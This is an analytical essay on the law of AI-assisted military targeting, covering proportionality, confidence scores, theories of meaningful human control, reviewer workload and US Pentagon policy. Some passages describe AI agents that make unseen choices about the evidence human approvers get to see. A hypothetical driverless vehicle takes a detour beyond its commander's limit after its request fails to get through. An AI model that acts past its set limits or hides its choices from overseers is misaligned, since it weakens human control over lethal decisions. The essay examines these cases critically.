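Courts judge an approver's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. An early example is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on the charge concerning Finnmark, because the situation as it appeared to him could have led him honestly to conclude that the destruction was necessary.

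Later judges have required an attacker's judgment to be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003 the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Earlier, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had said the judgment should be that of a "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would put the same value on a military gain.

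This test allows a range of lawful answers, since two careful commanders can weigh the same facts differently. It also punishes some kinds of ignorance. If the approver could have opened the source reports with one click and found that an informant contradicted the software, that information was reasonably available. An officer who knows that the software has never been accurate in cities cannot reasonably rely on it in one. If testers knew this and never told the officer, the officer may have acted reasonably while the armed force as a whole did not. (Criminal liability is a separate matter, because it depends largely on what the accused knew and intended.)

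### A building labelled with 92 per cent confidence

Suppose software labels a building in a contested town as a command post with 92 per cent confidence, and an officer has to decide whether to approve an attack on it. The officer first needs to know what the percentage measures. It may only show how highly the model scored "command post" relative to the other labels its developers gave it. If the only labels are "command post", "warehouse" and "dwelling", an ambulance dispatch centre with several aerials on its roof has to be given one of them, and "command post" may well score highest.

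Developers can calibrate a score so that about 92 of every 100 buildings scored at 92 per cent are command posts, at least among buildings like those in the test. The same score can mean a much lower probability in a place where command posts are rarer. Suppose half the buildings in the test were command posts, so that the odds before anyone looked at an image were 1 to 1. A score of 92 per cent means odds of 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1, so the evidence in the image multiplied the original odds by 11.5. If only one building in 100 in this town is a command post, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 11.5 gives 11.5 to 99, a probability of about 10 per cent that the building is a command post.

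The label also depends on what Wolf calls "proxy features", signs that tend to accompany the facts that make something a lawful target but are not those facts themselves. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army because few other people wear one. Aerials, parked vehicles and heavy radio traffic are weaker proxies for a military headquarters, since a police station or a telephone company may have them too. Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are reasonably independent. However, if the vehicles are there to repair the aerials, the two signs have a single innocent explanation.

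Even a correct label would leave open legal questions that the 92 per cent figure does not cover. The officer has to find out when the images were taken and whether the enemy's staff are still inside, because attacking an abandoned headquarters may offer no military advantage. The officer also needs to ask whether part of the building is a clinic, what the enemy's staff are directing, and how losing them would affect the enemy's operations.

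Wolf describes two kinds of human check that could catch a mistaken label. In a plausibility test, the officer looks at the software's result and some of its data and asks whether they seem right. A stronger check uses information the software did not. In this example, the officer could have a drone watch who enters the building, or ask whether an intercepted order came from it. Such a check takes time and will sometimes lead the officer to reject a real target, so its feasibility depends partly on how often the software is wrong.

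Another of Wolf's hypothetical cases shows why a fixed cut-off cannot replace these checks. In it, 99 per cent of the people who display every chosen sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters display every sign. A force that requires every sign will mark few civilians but miss half of the fighters. If it accepts people who display 90 per cent of the signs, it will find more fighters but also mark more civilians. A commander who sets the cut-off is therefore deciding how much risk to impose on civilians.

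Now suppose the extra checks succeed. An intercept and the drone footage both show that a brigade's staff are working in the building that morning, and the estimation software predicts four civilian deaths in the flats upstairs. The officer still cannot judge proportionality from that estimate alone, because it contains no information about the military advantage of the attack. Four deaths may not be excessive if the staff are directing an assault that is about to overrun a hospital, but they almost certainly would be if the staff are packing up after a ceasefire has been agreed.

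The figure of four can also leave out a lot about the harm. It might mean that four people live upstairs and would certainly die. It might also be the average of a 95 per cent chance that nobody is there and a 5 per cent chance that 80 people are sheltering in the stairwell. Damage models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as the loss of a transformer that powers a clinic. Before weighing the harm, the officer has to ask whether attacking after the residents leave for work would reduce the figure to zero.

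### Whether IHL requires a human decision

Everything so far assumes that a person makes the decision. Lawyers disagree on whether IHL requires this, and the question has become more practical. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

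The textual argument for requiring a human decision starts from Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify targets, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm. The treaty's drafters could only have imagined humans carrying out these duties. A program cannot owe a legal duty or answer for a breach. The ICRC therefore maintains that humans, not machines, must make the judgements the law requires. On this view, if a force lets software decide whether the expected harm is excessive, nobody is performing the duty to judge it.

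The phrase identifies who bears the duties but does not specify how closely each decision must be tied to a particular target. A commander who activates an air-defence system for one hour over an empty stretch of sea has in some sense decided upon an attack, even though the system will select which missile to intercept. The word "attack" can refer to one shot or to a longer operation. The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen goes further and calls the supposed requirement of human judgement erroneous, pointing out that states have never agreed on one.

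This leads to the view that only compliance counts. Its defenders observe that IHL exists to protect people from the effects of war. If a machine could reliably attack only soldiers and spare more civilians than a tired gunner would, they see little reason to require a human gunner. This argument is persuasive for rules with a checkable answer, such as the ban on attacking a marked ambulance. It is weaker for proportionality, which requires a reasonable judgement in advance. No later discovery can reveal the correct exchange between lives and military gain, and counting casualties would not show whether someone had made that judgement.

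The law may even require the use of AI as a precaution. Wolf treats the choice between human and AI-assisted classification as part of the duty to verify, and sees no inherent reason why the AI method should make more mistakes. If an army has a program that reliably spots civilians its analysts overlook, an approver who has the two minutes needed to use it and doesn't has arguably failed to do everything feasible. If the analysts are more accurate, the approver should arguably rely on them under the same duty. To know which method is more accurate, the army needs error rates for both under comparable conditions, and it may not have them.

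This argument supports using software as an additional check, but it does not support removing the person, because feasible precautions can include both. The text of IHL probably does not require a human to select every individual target, but it does require the people who plan or decide on an attack to make the legal judgements about it. If an approver clicks without being able to judge the target, the decision is human only in form, and the duty to verify is unmet unless others have carried it out.

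### Erosion of judgement or better compliance

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, thinks that such systems can weaken legal judgement even when a competent person remains in charge. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) warns that they may reduce proportionality to numerical computation. Dorsey's longer treatment, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), traces this habit to the Vietnam War, when American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure government control of the countryside. Its figures depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. On this account, the military preferred what it could count long before AI, and AI may strengthen that preference through speed and scale.

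Dorsey's clearest example predates modern AI. American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. Reported values ranged from zero to thirty. The value did not determine whether a strike was lawful, but Dorsey argues that it could act as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later judgements towards it. An officer with a limit of ten might accept a strike with nine expected deaths and stop looking for a way to reduce them to two. That would reverse the order of the duties, since the law requires all feasible precautions before anyone asks whether the remaining deaths are excessive. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

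Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, distinguishes software that supplies information from software that would advise whether a strike is proportionate, and considers the second kind unfit for its purpose. A machine-learning model compares a new case with patterns in its training data, whereas the commander has to judge a particular attack, including its military aim and the civilians at risk. The model also has to convert harm and advantage into comparable quantities, although the law provides no rate for doing so. Woodcock also argues that weighing lives involves a moral appreciation of their value, which a computer lacks.

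The claim about moral appreciation is the hardest to prove, but the case against such recommendations does not depend on it. Training a proportionality model would require thousands of past strikes labelled with correct answers, and no such dataset exists. A developer could use commanders' past decisions instead, but the model would then reproduce whatever those commanders had come to tolerate, including the effect of any cut-off value. A high success rate in testing would show only that the model's outputs matched the commanders' decisions.

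Woodcock raises a more limited concern about information systems. A program that estimates how many civilians are in a street selects what the commander sees, even though it does not make the decision. If it was trained on data from places where armed men were usually fighters, it may count shopkeepers who carry rifles as fighters, and the commander will then weigh too few civilians. If nobody can explain why the program left someone out of the civilian count, the commander will also have trouble justifying the attack afterwards.

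Those who expect AI to improve compliance point to the mistakes people make without it. Analysts overlook a family walking into the frame, forget which building is a clinic, or cannot work out in time which homes will lose water if a bomb breaks a main. Software could alert them in each case and update the harm estimate as conditions change. Dorsey accepts that AI can sometimes help prevent violations, citing work by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses on using it to reduce civilian harm. Dorsey's longer article also recognises misidentification as a primary cause of such harm. If so, a large improvement in identification could save more civilians than a small decline in deliberation would harm.

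Whether AI reduces civilian deaths depends partly on how many more attacks it makes possible. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and ten hit the wrong target. With AI, the error rate falls to 5 per cent, but the force now carries out 300 strikes a month and hits the wrong target 15 times. More civilians may die even though each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target. IHL mostly applies to each attack separately, so an approver may have met every duty in each of the 300.

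The optimists have the better case on identification, if realistic tests confirm the lower error rates. On proportionality, Dorsey and Woodcock are more convincing, because proportionality judgments have no error rate to improve. Their evidence that commanders lose the ability to judge is weaker. Dorsey relies in part on a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support, but a commander weighing a strike has a different task. Dorsey's proposed remedies are sensible even if that comparison fails. They include protecting time for legal deliberation, training officers on past cases rather than numerical limits, and comparing the civilian harm planners expected with the harm that occurred.

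## What would make human control meaningful

Dorsey's remedies assume that the person who approves a strike can do more than sign off on it. Lawyers, philosophers and military analysts have argued since 2013 about what that person must contribute, mostly under the name "meaningful human control". Most of them were writing about autonomous weapons, but their theories also apply to decision-support systems. One case is enough to compare the theories.

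Suppose an army's software nominates a farmhouse for attack. An officer sees the label "drone workshop", a score of 88, a satellite image and a three-line summary. The officer has never heard of the farmhouse and can press "approve" or "reject".

### The person who presses the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. The group replied that this promise ruled out very little, because somebody always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission. It also quoted a Ministry of Defence doctrine note that called letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step".

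Article 36 proposed that people should control each attack, and it set minimum requirements for this. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

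In the farmhouse case, the officer's click is a positive action and the log contains the name of someone to hold accountable, so whether the control is meaningful depends almost entirely on the information the officer has. A score of 88 gives the officer no reason for the nomination. A note that vans unload propellers there at night would give one, and the officer could then ask who saw the vans. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instructions.

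*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 think-tank paper by Horowitz and Scharre, presents a thought experiment in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but has no meaningful control over any of them. The paper concludes that meaningful control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively.

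Horowitz and Scharre based these components on how armed forces already fight. A robot arms control group had demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and they objected that people have used weapons without it since at least the catapult. For example, a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their view, the pilot still has control because he or she uses that information to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate.

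The officer therefore doesn't have to watch the farmhouse in person. If an analyst did, the analyst is responsible for that part of the decision, although the officer must not trust the analyst blindly. A program cannot be responsible for anything, so if a program did the earlier step, a person has to take over that part of the judgement, and the officer may be the only one left to do it. The officer also needs to know how often the program is wrong about farmhouses, so somebody must have tested it on them.

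Horowitz and Scharre insist that a workable definition of meaningful human control must not rule out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. This keeps the definition realistic but makes it poorly suited to criticising current practice. If hurried approval becomes normal, a definition that has to fit normal practice will count it as meaningful control.

### Whether different facts would change the outcome

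A theory from two philosophers at Delft University of Technology can avoid that problem because it concerns what a decision process responds to. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may stay indoors even when a person outside needs help, because the fear has made their decision process unresponsive to reasons. The two philosophers extend the idea to processes that include machines.

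Their "tracking" condition requires the whole arrangement, including the software, the interface and the people, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They illustrate it with a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

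The software in the farmhouse case might have learned to recognise workshops by the vans parked outside. To apply the tracking condition, suppose the vans belong to customers buying eggs. If the software would still label the farmhouse a workshop, and the officer would not find out and press "reject", then the army would attack the farmhouse whether or not it contained drones, and the officer's presence would make no difference. An army could test this by secretly mixing files on buildings it knows are harmless into the queue and counting how many the officers reject.

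The second condition, "tracing", requires that every outcome can be traced to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. This need not be the person who acted last. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to users of complex systems, who should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. An officer who starts a shift knowing there will be no time to open a source report may share responsibility for a later mistake, and so may the commander who set the pace.

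The theory doesn't settle whose reasons the system has to track, so a program that responded reliably to the aims of lawmakers or designers could satisfy the condition even if the officer's click contributed nothing to the decision. The two philosophers also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Control in their sense is necessary for an acceptable attack but doesn't make the attack lawful.

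### Control across a whole organisation

Merel Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 targeting practitioners, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong person. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), her post on the ICRC's blog, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot never sees the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to coordinates that someone else supplied. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or carries out a legal analysis.

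Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had examined the compound before take-off. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would miss this and might take the pilot for the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof therefore describes control as distributed across the targeting process, and asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

This is the most accurate description of how armies work. But Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reject the view that control at the planning stage is enough. One danger of that view, as the farmhouse shows, is that each person in a long chain may assume someone else checked the building and sign off when no one did. Ekelhof's account is reassuring only if the army can name the person who established that the building was a workshop and the evidence that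 person used.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing control with command. They start from "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. A commander would instead state an intent, set limits and let the machine act within them.

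Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional medical evacuation as their worked example. A driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery by a concealed route, and the commander orders it to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for permission, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should.

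Hepworth and colleagues intend the model for all military AI, including targeting. The officer might, for example, order the software to find drone workshops in one district and to leave out any building where families live. Writing such limits down is useful, and armies do assign responsibility through command. The detour is a poor precedent for an attack, however, because a commander can approve seven extra minutes on a hundred-minute drive afterwards but cannot undo a strike that killed more civilians than the limit allowed. Mission command among people also relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines cannot reciprocate that trust. A lieutenant carrying out a broad order also has legal duties of their own, while the software has none.

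### When software selects the evidence

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that newer software, AI agents built on large language models, moves the important judgements to a stage before the officer sees anything. These agents can turn an instruction in ordinary language into a plan, carry out the steps with other tools and determine when they have finished. Davidovic considers their use in data fusion, which merges reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. How far armies have progressed with this use is unclear, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support decisions from campaign planning to the attack itself.

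Suppose the officer's headquarters tells such an agent to find drone workshops. The agent has to decide what counts as a workshop and break the task into smaller goals. It may send a drone to look again at one farm and not at another, discard a report it rates as unreliable, and accept a lower level of confidence because its memory contains a similar case. It also decides when to consult a human. By the time the farmhouse appears on the screen, the agent has made dozens of choices that the officer doesn't know about and that affect whether the label is right.

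Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who receives an incomplete file from the police. According to the file, someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene, and the suspect owns the right type of gun. The file omits a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor brings the charge freely and in good faith, but what the police left out explains the wrongful charge. Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it forms part of an ordinary explanation of why the army struck this target. A final sign-off on evidence that an agent selected does not meet that standard, and Davidovic calls it window-dressing.

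The argument is strong against an officer who has only the agent's file, but weaker against officers in general. A real prosecutor can demand the rest of the file, and a defence lawyer has every reason to look for the video. Nobody looks for missing evidence on behalf of the farmhouse, but an army could appoint someone to do so. If that person found the evidence and stopped the attack, human judgement would be the main reason the farmhouse was still standing.

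In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Villar (2026) draws the line earlier. Villar accepts software that merely presents information, because people can still judge what it means. Villar argues that software that produces finished target profiles deprives people of the context they need, so they exercise control without judgement when they authorise a profile. On this view, software could show an officer images and intercepted calls, but not the label "drone workshop" derived from them. The distinction helps guide designers but is less clean than Villar suggests. Information systems also select what people see, as Woodcock warned, and an officer who receives a finished profile may still be able to open the original footage.

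### What a reviewer can catch

Under each of the theories, a person who merely confirms the software's output adds little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target and has evidence that the software did not use. This reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors but mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the sound targets. A second reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target, the time reported for some approvals in Gaza, and sees only the system's own file. This reviewer catches 5 per cent of the errors and also rejects 5 per cent of the sound targets.

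| Invented example: 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong | Independent evidence, 30 minutes each | System's file only, 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Sound targets approved | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 95 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.3% | 10% |
| Working time | 500 hours | 5.6 hours |

The hurried reviewer rejects 50 nominations without changing the error rate, because the rejected files contain the same mix of sound and wrong targets as the original pile. Rejecting 50 at random would have worked equally well. Adding more signatures would not help. Ten such reviewers in a row, each acting independently, would reject about 40 per cent of all the nominations, and one in ten of the remaining targets would still be wrong.

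The careful review takes 90 times as long as the quick method, but it prevents 75 more mistaken attacks for about 494 extra hours of work, or roughly six and a half hours per mistake. If only ten of the 1,000 nominations had been wrong, preventing each additional mistake would have taken about 66 hours. Wolf's comparison of the civilians a check would save with the military disadvantage it would cause would then come closer to favouring the quick method, although many people would consider 66 hours of staff time well worth spending to save a family's lives.

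When a target will still be there tomorrow, as a farmhouse will, the shortage of time for careful review is mostly the result of a staffing decision, though commentators often blame the pace of AI-assisted war. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited tempo of the recent war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That holds only if the decisions pass through one person or team in sequence. With 21 reviewers on duty at any time, an army could spend half an hour on each strike within the same day. It would need 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, a small number compared with the crews, analysts and mechanics behind 1,000 strikes. Extra staff would not help with a missile launcher that will disappear in ten minutes.

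### The conditions for a real check

The hypothetical reviewers differ in how much time and evidence they have, and the evidence matters more. With half an hour but only the system's file, the hurried reviewer could only reread the same three lines. The check has to be the stronger kind that Wolf describes, which uses information the software did not use.

Independent evidence may still not expose an error if the reviewer shares the assumptions built into the software. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A program that assesses people by the way they walk may flag a disabled civilian as a threat because its training data contained few people who move like that. A reviewer who also finds the movement suspicious will watch the footage and agree. Greipl expects time limits and similar safeguards to help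 but probably not to be enough, because assumptions enter a system at every stage from investment and design onwards.

Reviewers still need time to check a second source, and how much they need depends on the target. Confirming that an object is a tank may take seconds, while finding out who comes and goes at a farmhouse may take days. A fixed minimum review time for every nominated target would waste effort on the tank and could still be too short for the farmhouse.

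A competent reviewer has to know what a drone workshop looks like, what else might look like one, which mistakes the program tends to make and what the law requires. Few people know all of this, so the review may need a small team. Experiments on automation bias suggest that knowledge alone does not keep people from accepting a machine's advice too readily.

Finally, a refusal has to have an effect. Suppose the careful reviewer's superiors overrule half of all rejections, whether right or wrong. Forty of the 80 mistakes the reviewer caught then go back on the list, and the share of wrong targets rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent, even though the reviewer's work is just as good. Pressure can have the same effect without any overruling if officers have to justify rejecting many targets but not approving them.

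The power to refuse should also extend to lawful targets. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. The article's hypothetical example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. Software might identify the commander correctly, but that would not help decide whether the talks were worth more than the commander's death.

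### Proposals to redesign the review

Some writers want to use AI to check targets as well as to nominate them. The article in War on the Rocks accepts that armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed these systems make possible, and proposes software that would challenge every nomination on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The software would also bring up relevant precedents, warn of objections from allies and keep records that investigators could audit. It could make the case against striking the farmhouse, which no one otherwise makes. But if it reads the same merged data as the nominating program, it will tend to overlook the same gaps. It needs its own access to the sources, and the army needs to plant errors and measure how many it finds.

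The article also describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An opponent that only challenges the nominations on the list cannot reveal that a better target, or a less harmful way to achieve the same aim, is missing from it.

Davidovic would rely less on human approval where it can no longer serve its purpose. The proposals include tougher testing of people and machines together, and safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. A fixed rule could, for example, block any nomination within 200 metres of a known school. Davidovic also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on what the judgement is for. Good testing might replace some of the judgement meant to ensure safety, but it cannot replace judgement meant to respect the dignity of the people who may die.

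In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that states should stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. They write for Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The rules would prevent these systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and let people refuse to have their personal data used for targeting. A halt would remove the problem of the idle reviewer, but also any benefit from software that identifies targets better than people do. Guyot and Moyes regard those benefits as hypothetical and the harm as real. Their case would be weaker against an army that could publish measured error rates for its reviewers.

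### Objections

Many lawyers consider "meaningful human control" too vague to be a legal rule. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined further, and Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. Liu and Xu, in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), find that it still has no generally accepted definition and has not become part of IHL. The United Nations talks now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

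IHL contains other open terms, such as "feasible" and "excessive", which armies apply using procedures and precedents. Meaningful human control has far fewer of either. The phrase alone would therefore make a poor treaty rule, because governments could sign it while meaning different things. Cook responds by supporting the standard and adding a three-factor test. A rule that required access to an independent source, a trained reviewer and a record of refusals would be much harder to misread.

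The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* raises the opposite complaint, that one element of the concept adds nothing because it repeats what the law already demands of commanders. That may be true for commanders, but a standard for control could require software companies to put a link to the original footage next to the score, which the duty to verify a target does not require.

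Another objection is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. Article 36 conceded this in its first paper, adding that people can also choose to break the law. It replied that law depends on people repeatedly choosing to comply, and that this choice has value only if they could do otherwise. That answers the claim that a machine could take over the legal judgement, but it won't persuade someone whose only concern is reducing civilian deaths.

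For that person, the useful comparison is between the software alone and the software with a reviewer. In the invented example, a good reviewer reduces the share of wrong targets from 10 to 2.3 per cent, and a bad one leaves it unchanged. Human fallibility is therefore a stronger reason to improve reviewers' conditions than to remove reviewers. The case for review would weaken, though, if the software became accurate enough. With only ten wrong nominations in 1,000, the good reviewer would reject eight of them along with about 50 sound targets. An army might accept that loss to avoid eight mistaken attacks, but it could no longer claim that the loss was small.

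The most serious objection is that an officer who is kept in the loop but cannot really check anything may be there mainly to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American researcher, named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew on accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public criticism fell more on the pilots than on the automated cockpit they had to work in.

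In the farmhouse case, the log would record the officer's name but not that 200 other files were waiting or that the officer's screen had no link to the source reports. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and they expect such charges to be hard to uphold in court. Their tracing condition allows blame to pass from the officer to whoever designed the screen or set the pace of work.

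The objection is therefore strong against nominal approval but weak against approval given under proper conditions. Better conditions could still expose the officer to more blame. Once the screen has a link to the footage, an investigator can ask why the officer did not open it, even if there was never time. To apportion blame fairly, an army would have to record not only the officer's approval but also the length of the queue, the time available, the sources the officer could consult and what happened after earlier refusals.

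## What military policies and supplier contracts require

The officer reviewing the farmhouse can carry out a real check only if someone is required to provide the time, sources and training for it. IHL leaves most of these details to each state. Any that are written down appear in the armed forces' own policies and in the software suppliers' contracts.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It binds the whole department, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it, but not the CIA or an allied army. Because it is a policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

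The directive's main rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to judge each target, so setting the area and hours of an attack in advance may be enough.

Other, more concrete provisions require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from them. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off, and the military services must certify that operators have been trained. Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must follow the law of war.

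None of this requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text did not add it. Under that text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

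Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Under a US law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

Even the Pentagon has described the directive inaccurately. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes an official who said the department "maintains" in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive does not say this.

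### Why targeting software mostly falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, this exempts a program that only scores potential targets, because it does not fire a weapon. A lawyer could argue that software built into a particular missile battery is part of that weapon, but the requirements would still be fairly light. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and the definition expressly allows the machine to find, identify and prioritise potential targets, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. Such a weapon needs testing and a legal review but no approval from the three senior officials.

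How the directive applies then depends on who selected the target. If the software picks out the farmhouse and the officer presses "approve", the officer has formally selected it. The directive has no test for whether the officer gave the choice any thought.

The directive is also meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That definition fits a missile that veers off towards a bus, but it fits the farmhouse poorly because the missile would hit the building the officer chose. Most of the directive's safeguards concern how the weapon behaves, and here it would have worked correctly, although one could argue that the engagement was unintended because the officer never meant to attack an egg farm.

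Operators can also put software to a new use after it has been reviewed. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and was later used by its operators for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new legal review. Directive 3000.09 already requires new senior approval when an autonomous weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially. A program outside the directive can go from sorting video to proposing targets without triggering that requirement.

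CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap more reliably than stretching the current definition, but the Pentagon would have to decide how much ordinary office software to include.

### The softer rules and how officials follow them

Targeting software is still subject to the Pentagon's general principles for AI. Under the 2020 version, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", understand the technology well enough for their job and keep the ability to switch it off. A 2021 memo added six tenets of "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring.

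KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four officials answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use. The ten answers give only a rough idea of practice because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

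The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

Outsiders know even less about the stricter process for autonomous weapons. When DefenseScoop asked about it, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The public can read which three officials must approve a weapon, but not whether they have ever rejected one.

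Published policies are good evidence of what a government has committed to and which official is accountable for it. An investigator can later ask that official for the test results. But a policy cannot show whether an officer opened the source reports, and a government that publishes a strict policy may not be any stricter in practice.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a more modest revision of the directive's terms. No new version appears to have been released by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest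 available. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it approved in April.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wants. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respects the chain of command, but doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor who can stop a weapon but doesn't approve its targets would satisfy that definition. That role is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop.

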